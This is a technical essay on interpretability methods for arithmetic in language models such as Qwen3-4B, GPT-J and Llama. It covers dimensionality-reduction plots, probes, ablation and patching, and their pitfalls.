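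In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) studied three-digit sums in Llama-3-8B and found that, after about layer 17, the directions for a digit vary with the next higher digit. Changing the higher digit approximately rotates or reflects them. A plot coloured by the last digit could therefore look mixed even if the last digits separate neatly within each tens digit. A separate panel for each tens digit, all with the same axes, would reveal that separation.

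### Ten digit groups, each divided by carry

The final-layer plot by Wen and colleagues shows much more arithmetic structure. It plots Qwen3-4B's states after the final normalisation, from which the model predicts the fifth digit of a sum of three numbers. They ran UMAP with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two states but not on their lengths.

The dots form ten groups, one for each digit the model is about to write, and each group splits into three, one for each carry value. Dots whose raw sums have the same last digit lie along a curve that passes from group to group. For example, a raw sum of 1 gives the digit 1 without a carry, 2 with a carry of 1 and 3 with a carry of 2. Most of the model's errors lie in the sparse regions between groups.

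The ten groups aren't surprising, because the unembedding has to produce the next digit from these same states. The division by carry is more interesting because it isn't needed to produce the token, which is the same "3" whatever the carry was. Wen and colleagues selected the sums so that all three carries were equally common at this digit, which makes the division easier to see than it would be in random sums.

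When Wen and colleagues applied PCA to the same states, only the digit groups were visible, and the top two components held 18 per cent of the variance. They took this result as a sign that the arrangement is non-linear, but a simple linear arrangement would look much the same. If the centres of ten digit groups are all equally far apart, they spread evenly over nine directions, and no two-dimensional linear projection can show more than 2/9, or 22 per cent, of the variance between them. Variation within the groups lowers the figure further. The logistic regression that read the carry from the final layer is also linear, so a linear projection could show the carry with more than two dimensions, or with two better-chosen ones.

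They also compared the methods by trustworthiness, a score for how well a plot preserves neighbourhoods:

$$T = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \max\big(0,\; r(i,j) - k\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of states, $N_k(i)$ contains the $k$ dots closest to dot $i$ in the plot, and $r(i,j)$ is the rank of state $j$ among the neighbours of state $i$ in the full space. With $k = 50$, UMAP scored 0.995, t-SNE (another non-linear method) 0.991 and PCA 0.863. A random layout would score about 0.5. The formula penalises dots that are close in the plot but far apart in the full space. It hardly penalises plots for separating states that are close in the full space, so a plot can split a continuous curve into pieces and still score close to 1.

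The continuity of the curves is harder to judge because it may depend partly on the settings. The UMAP plot used 300 neighbours for each state. The 10,000 sums fall into 30 groups (ten digits with three carries), so each group has at most about 333 states on average. Many states must therefore have neighbours in another group, which makes UMAP more likely to draw bridges between groups. Rerunning it with 30 neighbours would show whether the bridges remain. The t-SNE plot shows similar groups and subdivisions, which is some reassurance.

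The best support comes from distances in the full 2,560-dimensional space, which don't depend on any plot. For raw sums ending in 3, Wen and colleagues measured how far each state lies from the centre of the states with digit 4 and a carry of 1. The distance grows in a V shape as the carry potential moves away from this group in either direction, and off-by-one errors lie in between. The same shape appears for other raw sums, but not clearly for those ending in 8 or 9, where a higher carry takes the digit from 9 back to 0.

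Wen and colleagues conclude that 0 and 9 are far apart, whereas they would be neighbors if the digits formed a circle. Probes by Sun and colleagues suggested such a circle in Gemma 2 2B. UMAP doesn't preserve shapes, so UMAP plots can't establish whether digits lie on a line or a circle. The full-space distances are better evidence for a gap between 0 and 9 in Qwen3-4B.

With four addends there are four possible carries, and some of the curves cross in the two-dimensional plot. Wen and colleagues call the crossings projection artefacts because they disappear in a three-dimensional UMAP plot. This is plausible, since curves that have to cross in two dimensions can usually pass one another in three. But the three-dimensional plot is a new fit rather than another view of the first, and measuring distances between the curves in the full space would be a stronger check.

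### Curves torn by the alignment

If UMAP runs separately at each layer, it can put the same groups in different places every time. Aligned UMAP arranges all the layers together and discourages dots from moving too far between them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *2-MAP*, describe a method of this type, which adds an alignment term to what UMAP minimises. In simplified form, the total is

$$\sum_{l} U\big(Y^{(l)}\big) \;+\; \beta \sum_{l} \sum_i \big\lVert y_i^{(l+1)} - y_i^{(l)} \big\rVert^2$$

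where $Y^{(l)}$ is the layout for layer $l$, $y_i^{(l)}$ is the dot for prompt $i$, and $U$ measures how badly the layout preserves that layer's neighbourhoods. The larger $\beta$ is, the less the dots move.

Wen and colleagues applied aligned UMAP to every layer of Qwen3-4B. From layer 1 to layer 23, the dots form ten large clusters, each containing ten small ones. The large clusters correspond to the digit the model has just written, which is the current input token, so they show the input and not the sum. Wen and colleagues suggest that the small clusters reflect either the digit before that or a signal about carries. The earlier digit seems more likely because it has ten possible values, while the carry has only three.

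At layer 24, the clusters merge into an ellipse, which gradually separates into curves for the different raw sums in the later layers. These curves look broken in the last panel, although they are continuous in the separate plot of the final layer. Wen and colleagues attribute the breaks to the alignment, which penalises large moves and so keeps the dots close to their early-layer clusters, breaking up the new curves. The umap-learn documentation page *How to use AlignedUMAP* describes the same trade-off, in which stronger alignment makes each individual layout worse.

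The alignment can also let later layers affect earlier ones. Wen and colleagues describe each layer's layout as depending on the layer before it, but according to umap-learn, a joint fit uses both earlier and later layers. Moving either of two linked dots changes the penalty in the formula, so each dot can affect where the other is placed. If they fitted all layers at once, layer 24 also influenced the panel for layer 23, and new structure could appear slightly too early. The change at layer 24 is still abrupt, and the probes, which don't depend on the plot, put it at the same layer. The timing of the gradual changes after it is less certain. Fitting UMAP separately to each layer would show whether the curves are ever really torn.

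### Checking a published plot

The first things to check are the axis limits and the share of variance in every panel. If the share is low, the next few components are easy to inspect. Ning and colleagues often computed six components and plotted all 15 pairs. For UMAP, the equivalent is to repeat the fit with other random seeds and numbers of neighbours. Ning and colleagues show six UMAP runs on LLaMA-7B. All six show the separation they were interested in, between attention and feed-forward outputs, but in three of them a few distant outliers squeezed the other dots into a smaller area.

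The same dots can also be coloured by other labels. For "23 + 45 =", useful labels are the first operand, the operation, the current token and the number of digits in the answer. If the groups match one of these labels as well as they match the answer, the plot can't show which of the two matters.

In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives the text, so a plot coloured by probability would look nearly the same as one coloured by truth. For the negated statements the correlation is −0.63, which makes it possible to tell truth and probability apart. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did poorly on truth overall, so probability alone doesn't explain why true and false statements separate.

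Shuffling the colours at random shows how much structure a reader would see by chance. Shuffling them only among prompts with the same operation is more informative. If most of the 4s come from subtraction and most of the 7s from addition, two coloured groups will remain after this shuffle, which means the groups in the original plot reflected the operation.

Shuffling is essential when the labels help to choose the axes, as in the plot along the difference between two averages. Suppose 200 states vary equally in all 4,096 directions, and 100 of them get the label 4 at random and the other 100 the label 7. On the axis between their averages, the two groups will lie about

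$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4096}{100}} \approx 9$$

standard deviations apart, even though the labels mean nothing. Real states vary mostly along fewer directions, which makes the effect smaller. With 100 equally important directions, the gap would be about 1.4 standard deviations. New prompts plotted on the same axis would show no gap on average, which is why half of the prompts have to stay out of the calculation.

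Finally, each panel should come with the accuracy of a probe on held-out prompts, because a layer can encode the answer even when the plot doesn't show it. If a straight gap separates two colours in a PCA plot, a linear boundary also separates them in the full space, so a linear probe that fails there probably had too little training data. Groups that look separate in a UMAP plot may have no such boundary, so a nearest-neighbour classifier suits them better.

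Testing the probe on a different kind of prompt is even better. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers, and in the two larger LLaMA-2 models these probes correctly labelled more than 95 per cent of the translation statements. For sums, a researcher could train the probe on prompts like "23 + 45 =" and test it on prompts like "The sum of 23 and 45 is".

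## Whether the layer that separates best is where the model computes

Probes and plots show what information can be read from a hidden state, but testing whether later layers use that information requires an intervention. The layers where interventions change the output most are often not the ones where a probe does best.

### Ablation and patching

Let $h$ be the hidden state at "=" after some layer, and let the columns of $P$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the part of the state under test. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, write the two standard interventions as

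$$h \mapsto h - PP^{\top}(h - \bar h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h \mapsto h + PP^{\top}(\tilde h - h)$$

The left formula defines ablation. The vector $\bar h$ is the average state over many prompts, so ablation gives the chosen part of the state the same value for every prompt and leaves the rest unchanged. The right formula defines patching, where $\tilde h$ is the state at the same layer and position in another prompt, called the donor. If $P$ spans the whole space, patching replaces the entire state with the donor's.

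If ablation lowers accuracy, the output depends on something in that part of the state, at that layer and position. If accuracy stays the same, either the later layers don't use that part or they get the same information elsewhere. Patching tests a more specific prediction, that with "23 + 46 =" as the donor for "23 + 45 =", the model should answer 69 instead of 68. Ablation can produce a wrong answer just by disrupting the model.

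But a successful patch of the whole state doesn't show that the model has already added the numbers, because the donor's state may hold 23 and 46 separately and later layers may add them.

Researchers can also patch the output of a single attention or feed-forward block and leave the rest of the residual stream as it was. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* does this with pairs of prompts. It inserts a block's output from the prompt with result $r$ into the run on the prompt with result $r'$. With $p$ for the model's probabilities before the patch and $q$ for those after it, the paper's score for the change simplifies to

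$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q(r)}{p(r)} + \frac{p(r')}{q(r')}\right) - 1$$

Suppose the patch raises the probability of $r$ from 0.01 to 0.04 and lowers that of $r'$ from 0.8 to 0.4. The score is (4 + 2)/2 − 1 = 2, which seems high, but the model still answers $r'$. A high score means that the block pushes the output towards the donor's result, but the block may not decide the answer alone.

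### Where an answer enters and where the state carries it

Imagine a model with 32 layers in which attention at layer 15 brings both operands to "=". The feed-forward block of layer 18 adds them and writes the sum into the residual stream, and no later layer deletes anything. Here is what each method would find:

| At "=" | Layer 14 | Layer 16 | Layer 18 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe for the sum | fails | may succeed by adding the operands | succeeds | succeeds |
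| Ablate the operands in the state | no effect | wrong answers | no effect | no effect |
| Ablate the sum in the state | no effect | no effect | wrong answers | wrong answers |
| Ablate the layer's feed-forward output | no effect | no effect | wrong answers | no effect |

Layer 18 stands out only in the last row. Ablating the sum in the state does as much damage at layer 25 as at layer 18, because the stream still carries the sum to the output. The last row would be less clear in a real model, since several blocks may compute the sum together, and a block may only strengthen or re-encode a sum that is already there.

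A layer can also contain structure that the model doesn't compute with. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Llama-3.1-8B, whose states for the months form a circle. When asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle.

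Patching can be made more specific by averaging. The prompts "23 + 45 =" and "30 + 38 =" share an answer but not their operands, so an average over many such prompts blurs the operands and keeps the answer:

$$\bar h_c = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} h_i$$

An informal experiment tried this on problems such as 7 × 24 = 168, with a model that writes one digit per token. It compared three kinds of donor: the average state for a whole answer, the average state for a digit in a given place, and the state from a single problem with the desired answer. With all three, the model was very unlikely to give the inserted answer when patched at layer 20. That answer's probability rose between layers 22 and 24, then levelled off.

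The logit lens output had barely begun to change by then, while a linear probe was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20. The most likely explanation for the probe's early confidence is that attention had already brought in some information about the operands and the probe did part of the calculation itself. The states from single-problem donors should contain the donor's operands, yet at layer 20 they hardly affected the answer, so the model must still have been collecting much of the information it needed from other positions after that layer.

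Averaging states across problems with the same answer is a better test of whether the state holds that answer for products than for sums. If the state stores each operand as a position along a line, the average over all sums equal to 68 still contains operands of about 34 and 34, which later layers could add to get 68 even if no state held the answer. For products equal to 168, the pairs 7 × 24, 8 × 21 and 12 × 14 average to 9 and about 19.7, so later layers that multiplied them would get 177 instead.

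### Four tests of the same states

Kumar and colleagues examined GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and two 32-layer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They used addition and multiplication problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and single-token answers, and analyzed only the problems that the model solved. They read the state at the final "=" after each of five layers: 4, 8, 14, 20 and 24 in GPT-J, and 4, 8, 16, 24 and 28 in the other two.

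At each layer they looked for 108 quantities, including the operands, their digits, carries, partial products and the digits of the answer. They repeated everything with the answer token's unembedding direction removed, and again with all states scaled to the same length. Each combination of model, task, layer, quantity and treatment is what they call a cell, which makes 4,860 cells. They put four questions to a cell:

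- **Decodability:** do the average states for different values of the quantity differ by more than they do after random shuffles of the values?
- **Shape:** do the states follow a named curve or surface, such as a circle or helix, clearly better than a smooth curve with no repeating part?
- **Ownership:** does the evidence for that shape grow after the removal of related quantities?
- **Causal use:** does ablating the shape's directions change the correct answer's logit by at least 0.5 more than ablating equally many random directions?

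In the untreated states, 89 per cent of 1,620 cells were decodable. Of the other 175 cells, 155 had too few problems per value to run the test, so almost 99 per cent of the testable cells passed. A test that nearly every cell passes provides little evidence about what a model computes. It is also lenient, because it doesn't require a probe to predict the value for new problems.

The best-supported shapes were nearly always ribbons (helices whose radius changes with the value) or tori (which combine two circles). But of the 1,330 shapes that went on to the ownership test, only 253 (19 per cent) belonged to the quantity under study. Kumar and colleagues call the rest inherited.

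### How 23 × 17 inherits its last digit

The last digit of 23 × 17 = 391 depends only on the last digits of the operands. Their product is 3 × 7 = 21, which gives the final 1 and a carry of 2. A probe that predicts the final 1 may therefore be detecting the intermediate product, 21, instead of the last digit of the answer.

To test for this, Kumar and colleagues listed the related quantities in advance, removed all their directions from the states and fitted the shape again. If $g$ is the evidence for the shape before the removal and $g^{\perp}$ the evidence afterwards, the verdict depends on

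$$\Delta = g - g^{\perp}$$

and the quantity owns its shape only if $\Delta$ is negative. The last digit of a product inherited its shape in all 30 cells that received a verdict.

That result follows from the arithmetic, and Kumar and colleagues say they expected it. Products that end in 1 come from last digits that multiply to 1, 21 or 81, so the average state for the answer digit 1 is a weighted average of the average states for those three partial products. If the model wrote the last digit into a separate direction, states for 21 and 24 would differ along it too, because those partial products give different last digits. Removing the partial product would then remove that direction too, so an inherited verdict can't show that the model hasn't computed the digit.

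The test is more informative when a quantity depends on two others and neither alone determines it. In GPT-J at layer 20, the raw sum of the tens column has a ribbon shape. The evidence for this ribbon almost doubled after both tens digits were removed from the state, whereas nothing of the sum would have remained if the state had only held the two digits separately. Ablating the ribbon's directions lowered accuracy by 35.5 points, so there is good reason to think that the model has added the digits and uses the result.

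The rule is also strict. Evidence is measured in nats (natural-log units), and 5 are usually enough to select a shape. Yet a shape whose evidence fell from 3,000 to 2,900 nats would count as inherited, and so would one that the removal didn't affect. So the 81 per cent is best read as the share of shapes that failed a demanding test, not the share that some other quantity fully explains.

Only 46 of the 1,330 cells met all four criteria. A low count is unsurprising, because 32 per cent reached the strictest grade for shape, 19 per cent passed for ownership and 42 per cent passed for causal use. If those results were independent, about 33 cells would pass all three. The 46 include 17 cells for the operands and 7 for column sums, but none for the complete sum, an answer digit or a carry.

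Whether a shape is owned or inherited also does not predict whether the model uses it. Ablation had a causal effect for 41 per cent of the owned shapes and 42 per cent of the inherited ones. An inherited direction can affect the output because the model may read the last digit straight from the directions of the partial product.

### The layers where ablation does most damage

For six core quantities per task, Kumar and colleagues ablated all the directions that their probe had found. These are the average losses in accuracy, in percentage points:

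| Model and task | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 14 or 16 | Layer 20 or 24 | Layer 24 or 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, addition | 1.9 | 15.6 | 53.0 | 17.1 | 12.2 |
| GPT-J, multiplication | −0.1 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama, addition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 6.4 | 15.3 |
| Llama, multiplication | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Pythia, addition | 0.5 | 1.5 | 47.3 | 19.1 | 29.5 |
| Pythia, multiplication | 0.6 | 9.4 | 26.4 | 6.2 | 5.6 |

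The middle layer is the most sensitive in five of the six rows. The exception is Llama multiplication, where another layer is more sensitive by half a point. When the researchers ablated only the directions of the fitted shape, the middle layer was the most sensitive in all six rows.

Readability and sensitivity differ most clearly at layer 4. Across all layers, 179 of the 180 untreated cells for core quantities were decodable, so at least 35 of the 36 at layer 4 were. Yet ablation there lowered performance by less than two points. This doesn't prove that the early information is useless, because attention can bring it to "=" again in a later layer. In Llama it may be redundant. Mamidanna and colleagues found that a closely related Llama model can solve most sums even when "=" has no information about the other numbers before layer 15.

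The figures don't establish that the models add at the middle layer, because they average over core quantities with different roles: the two operands, the sum, two digits of the answer and the carry. Once a model has added the operands, ablating them should no longer matter, so the average effect can fall even if the sum matters as much as before. Separate curves for the operands and the sum would show whether the addition happens at that layer.

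Five layers are also a coarse sample. In Llama, they include none between layers 16 and 24, a gap that contains most of the layers where probes first decode the answer reliably. The true peak could lie anywhere between layers 8 and 24.

### From operands to a sum in GPT-J

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* studies how GPT-J answers two-operand arithmetic questions. The attention blocks with the largest effect on the last token are in layers 11 to 18. Among the feed-forward blocks, layers 19 and 20 matter most when the two prompts being compared have different results. When the results are the same, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, layers 14 to 18 matter most, while the effect of attention follows the same pattern across layers as before. The paper concludes that attention brings the operands to the last token and that the feed-forward blocks around layer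 20 write the result.

The shift between layers is better evidence for this than the sharp drop in the size of the effects. When $r = r'$, the score above reduces to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(x + \frac{1}{x}\right) - 1, \qquad x = \frac{q(r)}{p(r)}$$

so doubling the answer's probability and halving it both score 0.25. With different results, raising a very unlikely answer from 0.01 to 0.04 alone contributes 1.5. Much of the drop could therefore come from the formula.

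What the blocks do with the operands is the subject of Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They describe the state for a number $a$ as a helix, a linear image of

$$\Big[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big] \quad \text{with } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

with one pair of waves for each period and a single linear term, nine numbers in all. Addition then becomes rotation, as on the circle of digits described earlier. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit of 23 + 45, and on the circle with period 100, 0.23 and 0.45 of a turn make 0.68.

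To test this, they took prompts with a wrong first operand and patched in the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state and 6.13 for the same number of principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. They conclude that in GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the operands to "=", feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and feed-forward blocks in layers 19 to 27 turn it into token scores.

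One step is missing. Turning one helix by another requires products of their coordinates, because

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate where the model calculates them. They also found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models.

### Many small rules in Llama

Nikankin and colleagues argue that Llama-3-8B does arithmetic with many simple rules rather than a single algorithm. In their account, feed-forward neurons from layer 16 onwards each follow one such rule. A neuron in layer 24, for example, is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the scores of 158 and nearby numbers, while other neurons raise the scores of other sets of numbers that include 158. The correct answer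 ends up with the highest score because it receives the largest total boost.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour, and 91 per cent of them fitted a rule from the researchers' list. The 96 per cent reported for their circuit of whole blocks and attention heads needs careful interpretation, because it is based on the correct token's logit divided by the highest logit. Ignoring a baseline correction, a circuit that gave the correct answer a logit of 19.2 and a wrong answer a logit of 20 would score 0.96, even though the wrong answer would be about twice as probable.

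Naganna and colleagues found that symbols, code and word problems share many of the same rules, but they looked for important neurons only from layer 16 upwards, because their probes had located the answer there. They didn't intervene on earlier layers, so their interventions show that the late neurons matter but can't confirm that the calculation starts where the probe first succeeds.

### Where the accounts disagree

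These are the layers that each account points to, counting from 0, with their depth in brackets:

| Account | Model | Operands reach the last token | Feed-forward blocks compute or write the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching of blocks | GPT-J | 11–18 (43–68%) | 19–20 (71–75%) |
| Number helix | GPT-J | mostly 9–14 (36–54%) | 14–18 to build it, 19–27 to write it out (54–100%) |
| Many small rules | Llama-3-8B | a few heads | from 16 (53–100%) |
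| Brief transfer | Llama-3-8B | 15–16 (50–53%) | after the transfer |

The accounts agree that attention acts first, followed by feed-forward blocks at the last token, but they disagree about how many layers move the operands. Mamidanna and colleagues' two layers are enough for most sums, but their pruned model kept only 71 per cent of Llama-3-8B's correct products and 50 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's. The full models therefore probably use more than those two layers to move operands, at least for multiplication.

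In GPT-J, swapping feed-forward outputs between two problems with the same sum, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, has the most effect at layers 14 to 18. The swap would have no effect if these layers' feed-forward blocks wrote only a helix for the sum, so their outputs probably still contain information about the individual operands. That is compatible with Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that the sum's helix fits better with each layer in this range. The prompts also differ between the two studies, because the swapping experiment used worded questions and all four operations.

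The dispute between rules and helices is harder to settle, and the two accounts may partly describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that is active for every even sum follows a rule, but it can do so by reading the helix's period-2 circle. Feucht and colleagues also find that Llama's base-10 addition uses features with periods 2, 5 and 10, which fits the helix account.

Accounts still differ on what the late neurons read. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be reading a result computed by earlier blocks or responding directly to certain pairs of operands. Its activity looks the same either way, because the operands determine the result. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits suggest that neurons from layer 19 on mostly read the sum. A more direct test would patch only the directions that encode the sum after layer 18, leaving those that encode the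 operands unchanged. The answer should change to the donor prompt's answer if the later neurons read the sum, and stay the same if they read the operands.

### Unnatural states, backups and dormant directions

An intervention can put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. If the states for ten digits lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, where no digit's state falls. Patching can also create inconsistent combinations, such as the operands 23 and 45 with a sum of 69. Later layers never received such states in training, so a wrong answer may result from the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the chosen quantity.

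Mamidanna and colleagues had this problem when they tried to stop tokens from exchanging information in the early layers. Copying each embedding forward, or letting each position attend only to itself, ruined performance when done for many layers. These simpler methods probably failed because they produced unnatural states, not because the model needs the early exchange, since the averaging described in the first section removed the same information and left accuracy high.

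Backups cause the opposite error. Suppose two directions each raise the correct answer's logit 3 above its nearest rival's. If a researcher ablates either one alone, the correct answer still has the highest logit, so the researcher will conclude that neither direction matters. Nikankin and colleagues similarly found that removing all the neurons for one rule in Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy on the problems that the rule covers by only 29 percentage points on average, from 95 per cent, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues don't claim that any of their shapes is necessary. Showing that would require removing every copy of a quantity at once.

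An intervention can also activate a route that the model normally doesn't use. Take a state with three coordinates. The first, $x_1$, is +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, but no later layer reads it. The second, $x_2$, is 0 for every real prompt. The third, $x_3$, is again ±1, and the model chooses its answer by the sign of

$$2x_3 + 6x_2$$

On real prompts, only $x_3$ affects the score. Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from a donor at $(1, 0, 1)$ into a state at $(-1, 0, -1)$. This gives $(0, 1, -1)$, and the score changes from −2 to 4. The model switches to the donor's answer, which makes it look as if the model had been using this direction on real prompts. Patching $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone would not change the score.

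Kumar and colleagues warn that their random directions can't rule out such dormant routes, since a random direction will rarely hit one. Random directions are also a weak control because they contain very little of the states' variance, so ablating them barely changes the state. Comparing each quantity's direction with others of similar variance would be fairer. Their method does avoid the simplest form of the dormant-route problem, because they build their directions from differences between average states, and a coordinate that is the same for every prompt, like $x_2$, contributes nothing to those differences.
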